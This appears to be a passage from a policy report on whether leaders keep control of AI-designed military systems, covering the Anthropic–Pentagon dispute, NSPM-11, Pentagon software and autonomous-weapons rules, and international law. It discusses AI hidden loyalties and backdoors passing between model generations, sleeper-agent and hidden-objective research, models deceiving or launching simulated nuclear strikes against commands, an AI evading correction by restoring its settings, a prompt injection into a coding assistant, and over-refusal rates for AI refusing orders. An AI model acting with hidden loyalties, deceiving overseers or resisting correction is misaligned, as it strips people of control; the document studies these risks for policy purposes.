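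Adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't help much either. If nine reviewers each score a design and their errors correlate at 0.5, their average score is about as reliable as the average from 1.8 independent reviewers. A quiz is very different from a weapons review, though, and models may differ more when they have to find a flaw than when they choose among ten answers. Officials would have to measure the correlation on their own designs.

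### Making use of a disagreement

Officials could start by planting 200 known flaws in some old designs and asking both models to find them. If each model misses 20, they should have about two misses in common when their errors are independent, and about 11 when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Counting shared misses is a much better guide to independence than checking whether the models come from different companies. The test covers only the kinds of flaw that officials thought to plant, so it also makes sense to choose models whose developers used different data and methods and didn't train one model on the other's answers.

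At least some of the reviewers should be human, because human engineers learn their trade differently from a language model and are likely to overlook different things. These reviewers need the code, the trial data and a way to reach the leader, which Tizard lacked when he challenged Lindemann's bombing estimate.

The leader also needs a rule for when reviewers disagree. Suppose two independent reviewers each miss 10 percent of flawed designs and wrongly reject 10 percent of sound ones. If the government requires approval from both, it accepts only 1 percent of flawed designs but rejects 19 percent of sound ones. If it requires approval from only one, it accepts 19 percent of flawed designs and rejects 1 percent of sound ones. The better rule depends on whether the leader is more afraid of a faulty air defence or of having none, which is a political judgement that reviewers can't make for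 the leader.

It's best to choose the rule for settling disputes between reviewers before they report, while nobody knows whom it will favour. The rule should include what the country will use in the meantime, because a leader with no working air defence will be tempted to side with whichever reviewer approves the program. Where possible, it should require a test instead of a vote. If two models give opposite answers about whether the program ignores the border town, officials can simulate an attack on the town and check. But if the models give different predictions about whether the neighbour's generals will back down, officials can't simulate that with any confidence, and the leader will have to decide which adviser to believe.

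## If the leader is not in control, who is?

When a leader loses control of a tool, nobody else necessarily gains it. If the interceptor program leaves the border town undefended when the leader wanted it defended, an engineer at the supplier, a foreign spy or the AI itself may have wanted that outcome, or nobody may have. The counterfactual test is useful here because it can be applied to anyone. If the engineer could have wanted a different program and got it, the engineer has some control over the program.

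### The company that supplies the AI

The company that trained the model is the most obvious candidate. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed both the extent and the limits of such a company's power over a large government.

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for military customers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two bans.

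The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive defence systems, or he might use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

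The government has a serious case, because voters can remove a president who fights a war badly but not a company's executives. Commanders also need to know that a system will work during an operation. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, recalled Anthropic's leaders telling him that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. If so, a company executive would have had a say in some military operations. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

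Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions. But he argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing laws were not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Neither side in the California case disputed that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two limits. Once Claude was running on the Pentagon's systems, the company couldn't see what people asked it, alter it or shut it down.

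The courts have disagreed. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, and that the company didn't fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

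The appeals judges disagreed about what counts as manipulating a product. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority thought Anthropic's motives didn't matter. It accepted that the company might have no remote switch, but said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for deception and sabotage, whereas Anthropic had enforced its terms openly.

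On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, DefenseScoop, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime, the ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work.

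The Pentagon was able to replace its supplier fairly quickly, whoever wins in court. Its chief technology officer said in September that about 90 percent of its classified AI work had already moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). That took roughly seven months. A supplier has limited power over a customer who can leave this easily, especially if the supplier's restrictions are in a contract the customer has read.

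But replacing an adviser doesn't replace the tools it has already designed. If the leader in the missile-defence example cancels the contract, the interceptor program will keep running, with the capital's weight *V* still set at 40.

Few other governments could have replaced a supplier so easily. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) reports that the US government put export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026, and that Anthropic responded by disabling access to them worldwide. Constantin notes that developers in India lost access overnight. A foreign leader with an American AI adviser may therefore depend on the American government as much as on the company that supplies it.

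### When a company's defaults become policy

Even a company that has no bad intentions and never interferes in an operation can influence what an army does. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) argue that the rules a company builds into its model can become the practical limits of military action. They call a state's ability to keep authority over those limits *decision sovereignty*, and describe five ways a state can lose it. The supplier can build refusals into the model, change the model's behaviour in an update, or threaten to withdraw it. The supplier may also be the only one who can find out why the model suppressed an answer. Finally, military staff may gradually adapt their expectations to what the model does readily.

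A small civilian case shows how this can happen by accident. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. For a while, Claude's default settings somewhat limited the government's work on disease, though nobody at Anthropic had decided that they should. The company worked with the agency to fix the problem.

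If a model refuses to plan an attack on a power station, the staff know that they have to plan it themselves or use another model. But if the model ranks such attacks last, the staff may never read that far. After a year, they may come to see the model's usual plans as normal, and the commander would then be following a policy that no government had debated.

Similarly, a model might by default weight a capital 40 times as heavily as a border town. Every country that asked it for a missile defence without changing this default would get the same *V*. If nobody at the company knew about the default, the company would greatly influence who gets defended but have no more control than the leader.

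Wei and Shu's argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often a supplier's defaults have changed a military decision. It's also hard to say what a neutral default would be, because any program that assigns interceptors needs a value for *V*, and if the leader doesn't choose it, somebody or something else has to.

### When companies know first

A company can also have power because it learns something before the government does. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

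Governments used to be ahead in cryptography. Mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ worked out the principles of public-key cryptography a few years before academics published them in the 1970s, and the method now protects most online payments. This time, companies told the American government about a discovery that would be valuable to any spy agency. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, heard about it from its American partner through classified channels.

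The British agency could still tell its government that the claim was true. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, but didn't name the affected algorithms. Checking a reported weakness in cryptography is usually much easier than finding one, so a state can benefit from experts who would never have made the discovery themselves.

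Judging how much the discovery mattered was harder. *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the American government said there was no immediate threat, while its own National Security Agency (NSA) took a graver view. The office of the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, endorsed the NSA's assessment but described the danger as neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). A head of government would still have had to decide how quickly to spend money on replacing old systems.

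Experts can confirm the weaknesses a company shows them, but not that it has shown them everything. Nothing suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI held anything back from the American government. But a leader without a comparable research programme would have no good way to find out if a company did.

### A loyalty that nobody can see

In its memo on Anthropic, the Pentagon worried that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The California court found almost nothing in the record to support this. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That concession was a good reason not to single out Anthropic, but it gave little reassurance about the other models.

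A system has a *hidden loyalty* if it is secretly disposed to serve someone other than its lawful user. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use these "secret loyalties", as the paper calls them, to seize power. The group might be a few executives or engineers at an AI company, government officials, or a foreign state that had gained access to a company's systems.

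A bribed general also has a hidden loyalty, but a general is one person, commands one part of the army, and might confess or change sides. Thousands of copies of one model could share the same loyalty. They could serve faithfully for years and betray the leader only in a crisis. The interceptor program might defend both places whenever officials tested it, and fail only when the person it secretly served wanted the capital to fall.

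Davidson and colleagues also worry that a hidden loyalty could spread from one AI system to the next. AI models now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, including writing code, producing training material and judging the results. A disloyal model that did this work could try to give its successor the same loyalty. Whoever planted the first loyalty would need to act only once, perhaps years before any army used the resulting systems. Later engineers could be honest and still build disloyal weapons. The more checking they left to the existing model, the less likely they would be to notice.

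This chain could also break. If each new generation had an 80 percent chance of inheriting the loyalty undetected, only about one in three chains would last through five generations. Each handover gives honest engineers another chance to find the problem, and ordinary training might remove the loyalty by accident. But more capable models might be better at passing it on, which would improve the odds with each generation.

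No public evidence shows that any government has used an AI with a hidden loyalty. Experiments on finding and removing hidden behaviours in AI models have had mixed results. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately gave models hidden behaviours and found that standard safety training often failed to remove them. The following year Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which couldn't examine the model's internal workings or training data, did not. Most governments that buy an AI adviser probably have similarly limited access.

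### An AI with aims of its own

An AI can deprive a leader of control by making a mistake, but that doesn't put the AI in control. Suppose the advisory AI set *V* at 40 because it misunderstood its instructions. If an official discovers this and changes *V* to 10, the program will defend the town and the problem is over. But an AI that wanted the town undefended might respond by classifying the missile heading for the town as a decoy, or by restoring the old weight in the next version.

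By the same counterfactual test, an AI controls an outcome if the outcome would follow the AI's aims even when people tried to change it. To control the missile defence, the AI would need an aim that stayed much the same across situations, and enough understanding of the government to predict how officials would try to correct it. It would also need a way to get round them, such as writing the next version of the program, but it wouldn't need to be conscious or to hate anyone.

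In some experiments, models have disobeyed orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) discusses a 2024 experiment in which five models played national decision-makers in simulated conflicts. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some deceived people without being told to, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

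These results are a good reason not to give such a model a weapon, but they are weak evidence that it has aims of its own. A model that launches a simulated missile may be imitating the many stories in which someone does. Researchers would have to see the model pursue the same result in different circumstances, and adapt when people blocked it, to find a lasting aim. The GPT-6.1 Astra model that OpenAI withheld in September came closer to this, because it tried to deceive its developers. Still, exceeding instructions on a task is very different from planning to take over a country's defences.

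An AI with such a plan would have good reason to hide it, so a lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for an ordinary fault. But almost any suspicion can be defended by saying the evidence is hidden, and a leader can't govern while assuming that every helpful answer is part of a plot. It makes more sense to look for attempts to avoid correction, which an AI that is merely wrong would have no reason to make.

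### Nobody at all

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI or conspirator seizes it. Governments, companies and cultures do what people want partly because they need people. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and has to treat them well enough to keep them working. If AI does most of this work, the state needs its citizens less and has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue, which often listen less to their citizens because they don't depend on their taxes.

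Each step towards this could be sensible. A defence ministry adopts an AI planner because a neighbouring country has one. The finance ministry then needs its own AI to examine the planner's budgets, and parliament needs another to follow the argument between them. Ten years later, the leader wants to change the country's defence policy and discovers that the plans, budgets and officer training are all based on a *V* of 40. Nobody argues for that number, but changing it would mean changing all of them at once, and the neighbour might attack in the meantime.

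The American nuclear war plan partly fits this picture, since presidents didn't get the options they wanted even though no general had seized power. But it wasn't purely a case of drift, because the planners actively kept outsiders away. The plan eventually changed because civilians still had the power to insist on it.

Critics of the theory can argue that a state that no longer needs its citizens' labour may still have elections, courts and an army that obeys the law. By Sienicki and Sienicki's standard, its people would then not have lost their influence for good. If AI systems do what their users ask, citizens could also use them to monitor the government and warn that they were losing influence. On this view, the theory holds only if AI systems behave badly or people see the danger and fail to act.

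Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that people often see a danger and fail to act, particularly when they are competing. A leader may know that a slower, more understandable missile defence would be easier to control, and still reject it because a neighbouring country has a faster one. This mechanism is plausible, but its strength is mostly a guess, and it predicts very little about any particular decision. If a leader asks for a different *V* and gets it the following week, the institutions are still within the leader's control.

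### Should the leader be in control?

People who live under a bad leader may doubt that the leader should control the country's weapons. The philosopher Sven Nyholm has pointed out that control isn't always good. People generally value self-control, but they object to one person controlling another. Nyholm was mainly discussing robots that resemble people, but the distinction matters for governments too. A leader who controls an army or a surveillance system also has power over everyone it can be used against.

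Leaders have always had to persuade other people to carry out their orders, and sometimes those people refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take power, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal doesn't always work. In May 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army removed him, and soldiers fired on the protesters a few weeks later.

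Davidson and colleagues see losing this check as one of the main ways AI could make coups easier. A president who wants to ignore an election result currently needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials. If obedient AI systems can do their jobs, the president may need only a few technicians. Such a president would pass every test of control in the missile-defence example, because the tools would do exactly what their lawful user wanted, even when the orders were illegitimate.

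Amodei's reasons for limiting Claude show that such limits can either support a leader's control or restrict it. If Claude isn't reliable enough to choose whom to kill, keeping it out of autonomous weapons helps a commander stay in control. But in a January 2026 essay, Amodei also called for limits on government use of AI to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Such limits restrict what a leader can do even if the technology works perfectly.

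Several people have proposed that AI systems should refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers are supposed to. In 2025 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued for "law-following AI", which would obey its users only within the law, over "AI henchmen", which would be loyal to their users but willing to break the law for them. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It reasons that such seizures have historically needed many people's help, so people could hinder them by refusing, and hopes that Claude's refusal can act as a similar check.

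The objection is that these refusals would let a machine overrule an elected leader. Lawyers often disagree about whether a strike or a surveillance programme is lawful. An AI would have to follow one view, and a company would have trained it to do so. Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" is stronger here than it was against the contract, because the Pentagon could read the contract beforehand.

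Mistaken refusals could also be common. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and an AI refuses 99 percent of unlawful orders but also 1 percent of lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it would refuse about 100 lawful ones and one unlawful one. If it refused only flagrant crimes, such as firing on a peaceful crowd, it might wrongly refuse one lawful order in 100,000. About nine in ten of its refusals would be right if the unlawful orders were flagrant enough for it to recognise. Such a system would probably obey an unlawful order if a lawyer found a respectable argument for it.

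Human soldiers face much the same difficulty, and most armies still expect them to refuse an obviously criminal order. An AI's refusal also needn't be final if a human officer can do the job instead. The leader then has to persuade that officer, which is the check that existed before. This protection disappears if no human is left who can do the job.

It also matters who writes the rules. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, asks whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits on military AI, and he prefers Congress. A refusal based on a law passed by elected representatives is much easier to defend than one a company chose. But Michael Horowitz observes in the same publication that human accountability works only if the people enforcing the rules respect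 institutional checks. A leader who is prepared to ignore Congress will probably also order engineers to remove the refusals.

All refusals may look alike to the leader. If the interceptor program won't launch, it may be following the law, a company's policy or an order from someone it secretly serves, or it may have a bug. A leader who has never seen the rules for refusal cannot tell which, and may have only minutes to decide whether to override the program.

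## What do the rules in force require?

A government can regulate how people use a tool, who answers for it, or how someone designs it. A rule about use might require an operator who can stop the interceptor program during an attack, and a rule about responsibility might make the head of government answer for the result. Both are useful, but a country could follow them without anyone noticing that an AI had decided the capital was worth 40 border towns. Only a rule about design would be likely to reveal that.

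The United States has published unusually detailed rules on military AI, including one on software that an AI has written.

### The June memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, covers AI in the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national-security bodies. It requires any AI they adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines "controllability" as the ability to watch how a system operates and its results, and to "take corrective action as needed". "Steerability" is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues chosen objectives.

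Neither definition specifies who must have the ability. If an engineer at the supplier can set *V*, the capital's weight, to any value, the program is steerable, even if the leader has never heard of *V*. Controllability would help more, because officials who monitored the outcome of an attack, or of a realistic exercise, would see that the town had received no interceptors. They could then correct the program, though after a real attack the correction would come too late for the town.

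The memorandum certainly covers the advisory AI. It may not cover the program the AI wrote, because a program that only follows fixed rules may not count as AI.

NSPM-11 also restricts suppliers, largely because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Much depends on how the contracts put the policy into words. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, said she was waiting to see what the policy would look like as a contract clause.

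This rule protects a leader from a supplier with a remote switch, but not from a choice built into the program before delivery. Requiring the government to approve changes helps only if the government can judge them. If the supplier delivers a new version with a *V* of 60 and an official approves it without understanding it, both have complied with the rule.

Responsibility stays in the chain of command. Commanders and heads of agencies are responsible for ensuring that their organisations respect free speech, privacy and other civil liberties when they use AI. This partly meets the tracing condition, but only if the person responsible for the system can also understand it. The memorandum requires a training curriculum on the capabilities and limits of current AI, but a general course won't teach an officer what a particular program does when three interceptors remain.

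### Autonomous weapons

NSPM-11 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, told Breaking Defense that this was enough time for modest changes but not a sweeping overhaul. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that resulted from targeting recommendations.

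The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), published on 23 September, still described revision of the directive as a proposal and used the existing review process as its main example. The Pentagon published the 2012 and 2023 versions, so it would probably have published a new one too. The 2023 text is therefore the best guide to the policy in force.

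The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must check that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and must look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator.

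Some requirements concern the weapon's design. Its technologies and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also require relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and how it was developed. A strict reading would rule out an interceptor program that no official could understand. But "appropriate" is vague, and a ministry could argue that good documentation and a long test record are enough. The relevant personnel also need not include the head of government.

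Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before use. In the first review, the officials examine how the weapon selects and engages targets, and whether that process accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target.

Officials may never hold such a meeting about a missile defence. The directive exempts weapons that defend staffed installations against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they fire only at objects and an operator can step in. It's debatable whether a capital city counts as an installation. If it does, the interceptor program needs testing and a legal review but not the senior officials' approval. The exemption is understandable, because armed forces have used such defences for decades and nobody can approve each shot in time. But these defences include the Patriot, which was involved in the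 fatal accidents of 2003.

Even a full review might overlook *V*, because the directive is mainly meant to prevent "unintended engagements", in which a weapon uses force against people or objects that its commanders didn't mean to attack, such as when an interceptor hits an airliner. A program that leaves a town undefended hasn't attacked anyone, and if it was designed to minimise expected loss with a *V* of 40, it hasn't malfunctioned either.

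Later changes to *V* might also go unreviewed. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, targets or expected opposition differ substantially from what the officials approved. Raising *V* from 10 to 40 changes one number, so an official could reasonably consider the result the same program. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, and missiles across the border would probably qualify as such a need.

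The directive also covers only weapon systems, which leaves out cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and most advisory AI. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software which selects targets should itself count as a weapon. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, an INSS paper published by the National Defense University, calls the directive necessary but insufficient for the AI that armed forces now have.

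### Code written by AI

The American rule closest to the leader's problem is Instruction 8430.01, which took effect on 8 September 2026. It covers nearly all of the Pentagon's software, including software in weapons. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction classes AI-generated code as "unverified input". Engineers must review and test it as they would code written by hand, and look specifically for security holes, safety implications, logical errors and subtle bugs. A human must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security.

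Developers remain fully accountable for code that an AI wrote. They therefore can't use the AI as an excuse, and they have a reason to read the code. They must also keep a *provenance record*, which lists the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software.

In the missile-defence example, if one model both wrote the interceptor program and generated the simulated attacks, it should appear in the record twice. An official who understood none of the code could then see that the tests weren't independent, and ask for simulated attacks from another source. The record probably wouldn't show that the same model had also drafted the two-page summary, because a summary isn't software.

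There is some evidence that engineers take reviews seriously. In GovCIO's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*, Leroy Mrozowski, who leads software modernisation at a navy weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, says that teams there reject about 70 percent of AI-generated code before it goes into use. But at that rate they have to examine 100,000 lines to keep about 30,000, and the work grows with every new version.

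Provenance is also hard to record. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* warns that AI-generated code complicates the usual inventory of a program's components, because code that an agent has substantially rewritten no longer has the same origin as the human original. Coding tools are themselves software, and developers often build them with AI. War on the Rocks reports that in July 2025 an attacker inserted a malicious instruction into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with more than 964,000 installations. The instruction was meant to make the AI wipe users' systems, and it failed only because the attacker had made a syntax error.

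Officials couldn't tell from a record of such a tool's name and version that someone had tampered with it. But once they learned of the tampering, they could use their records to find every program the tool had helped to write. They could do the same if they learned that a model had a hidden loyalty or tended to undervalue small towns.

The instruction has gaps early and late in a program's development. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) excludes research and early prototypes until someone buys the software or puts it into operation. An AI could therefore choose *V* in a prototype before anyone had to keep a record, and the engineers who later turned the prototype into a weapon might take *V* as given. Officials can also grant exceptions to the policy.

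More importantly, engineers who follow the instruction may have no reason to object to a *V* of 40. The code works as designed, and the value isn't a bug or a security hole. A thoughtful reviewer might see that it affects safety, but would then have to realise that the decision belongs to the head of government and find a way to raise it.

The instruction does require engineers to work from measurable requirements traceable to the functions the mission depends on. An engineer could easily trace "minimise expected loss" to the defence of the country. But the AI chose *V* while meeting that requirement, and tracing requirements to a mission doesn't show which human, if any, made such choices. The provenance record lists the model that wrote the program, but not the decisions the model made.

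### Who carries out the checks?

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is meant to help the department apply its ethical principles for AI. In a report published on 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. Oliverio (2026) adds in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the working council for the plan didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the GAO that they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

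The division belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which no longer reports directly to the deputy defence secretary. Some analysts worried that the move would sideline the office. But Andrew Mapes, one of its leaders, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it could now deliver AI to the department much more quickly. Both could be right, since an office can get better at supplying AI while losing some of its influence over decisions about whether a system is ready.

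The cuts to the independent weapons-testing office may matter more for the interceptor program. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers would judge how the weapon performed in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to about 45 and end its contractor support. He argued that some of its work was redundant and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

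Under the 2023 directive, this office sets standards for testing autonomous weapons, judges whether major systems have met them, and decides what data to collect once a weapon is in use. The software instruction also requires testers to accept validated results from automated tests as evidence, if the tests are realistic enough. With half the staff, the office will probably depend more on such results. Someone has to notice if the AI that wrote the program also wrote the automated tests.

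*GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the Department of Defense lost about 10 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025 without consistently analysing the consequences. Nobody has shown that the cuts let a faulty weapon through, but without that analysis it would be hard to tell.

### International law

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a government to determine, before adopting a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 countries have joined the protocol, including China and Russia. The United States hasn't, but Wood and Hamilton note that it has reviewed weapons under its own policy since 1974.

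Lawyers need to know how an interceptor program behaves to judge it. They might ask how it tells a missile from an airliner, for instance, and refuse to approve it without an answer, so a rule about lawful use can force people to examine the design. But lawyers could be satisfied with the answer and have no objection to *V*. The protocol requires governments to take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians, without settling which town should come first when interceptors run short. Each country also carries out its own review and doesn't have to publish the result.

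Frequent retraining makes these reviews harder. Wood and Hamilton explain that armed forces have good reasons to retrain a model on new battlefield data, but that testing it properly can take longer than building the next version. Small changes in the data can also alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. If a review takes a month and the supplier retrains the radar classifier every week, the approved version will be about four versions old by the time it is approved.

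Diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing rules specific to autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those that opposed a mandate. According to Jurist, the conference instead asked a group of government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

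The conference's president called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Campaigners counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But even a strong treaty might do little about *V*, because critics object less to missile defences than to any other kind of autonomous weapon.

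### Nuclear weapons and China's rules

American nuclear policy has come closer to regulating advice. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing decisions ..." about starting or ending nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the commitment to what happens before the president decides. Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment later that year.

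In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, describes the statement as much simpler and narrower than the American commitment. He wouldn't call it an agreement, though he thinks it shows that the two countries share an intention. The statement doesn't cover an AI that detects an attack or recommends a response.

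That omission is partly deliberate. Chris McGuire, another former official, told ChinaTalk that it would be "profoundly wrong" to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, because AI could greatly improve early warning. Vaddi thinks AI might give a president more time and better information. He also imagines a future president who approves "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike their own targets. The United States has no nuclear weapons that work this way. If it did, the president would have decided to use them, as Kennedy would have by ordering SIOP-62, but might know little about what the decision involved.

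Even under the broader American wording, the strength of the safeguard depends on what the human in the loop does. An analyst may read an AI's assessment, understand the evidence and reject a weak conclusion, but one who just forwards the assessment under their own name also counts as being in the loop. A report of that second kind nearly led American forces to board the Chinese ship.

China's public rules are much clearer about who commands the armed forces than about how to design a weapon. The constitution gives command to a Central Military Commission and makes its chairman responsible for the commission's work. The National Defence Law places the forces under the leadership of the Communist Party. Political officers serve alongside military commanders, which gives the Party a separate source of information about whether its officers are loyal. This is a strong system for controlling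 people, but a political officer could vet every programmer on the interceptor project, find them all loyal, and learn nothing about *V*.

In a 2021 position paper, China called for military AI weapons to stay under human control, with people able to stop them at any time. Like NSPM-11's definition of controllability, this concerns weapons in use. The Chinese armed forces don't appear to have published detailed rules for reviewing AI-written software, if they have any. Article 36 requires China to review new weapons, but outsiders can't easily tell how it carries out these reviews.

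### From the leader's aim to the attack

Suppose the leader's country adopts all the American rules and also joins the 1977 protocol. The table follows the interceptor program through each step.

| Step | What the rules require | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The leader states an aim | Nothing specific | Nobody asks how much the capital matters relative to the town |
| The AI designs the program | A record of the models, versions and main datasets; relevant personnel with an appropriate understanding of the technology | The AI sets *V* at 40, and nobody has to record the choice |
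| Engineers review the code | A search for errors, and human approval of changes critical to safety or security | The reviewer sees no error |
| Officials test the program | Realistic trials against an enemy who adapts | The trials count missiles stopped and treat a *V* of 40 as correct |
| Lawyers review the weapon | A finding that its use would be lawful | A *V* of 40 is lawful |
| Officials write the summary | Nothing specific | The summary leaves out *V* |
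| The leader approves the program | Responsibility in the chain of command, and senior reviews unless the program is exempt | The leader answers for a choice they never saw |
| The program fights | An operator who can intervene, and monitoring of the outcome | The operator can stop a launch, but has only minutes to notice that the town has no defence |

These rules would catch many serious mistakes. They would make it harder for a supplier to disable the program, for a careless engineer to install unread code, or for anyone to hide that one model had written both the program and its tests. The rules are weakest when an aim stated in ordinary language is turned into a design and when the finished design is summarized. Officials can meet every requirement in the table without telling the leader which choices the AI made on the leader's behalf.

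A rule requiring leaders to approve the design choices in their tools would be hard to write. Any large program contains thousands of choices, and a leader who had to approve them all would not read them properly. Someone has to decide which choices are political, but the rules don't assign that job to anyone.

A war plan would get even less scrutiny. NSPM-11 would require the AI that drafted it to be steerable and controllable, and any attack would have to obey the law of war. But the plan is neither a weapon nor software, so neither the autonomous-weapons directive nor the software instruction would cover it. A leader who received an AI-written war plan on paper might get no record of which model had written it.

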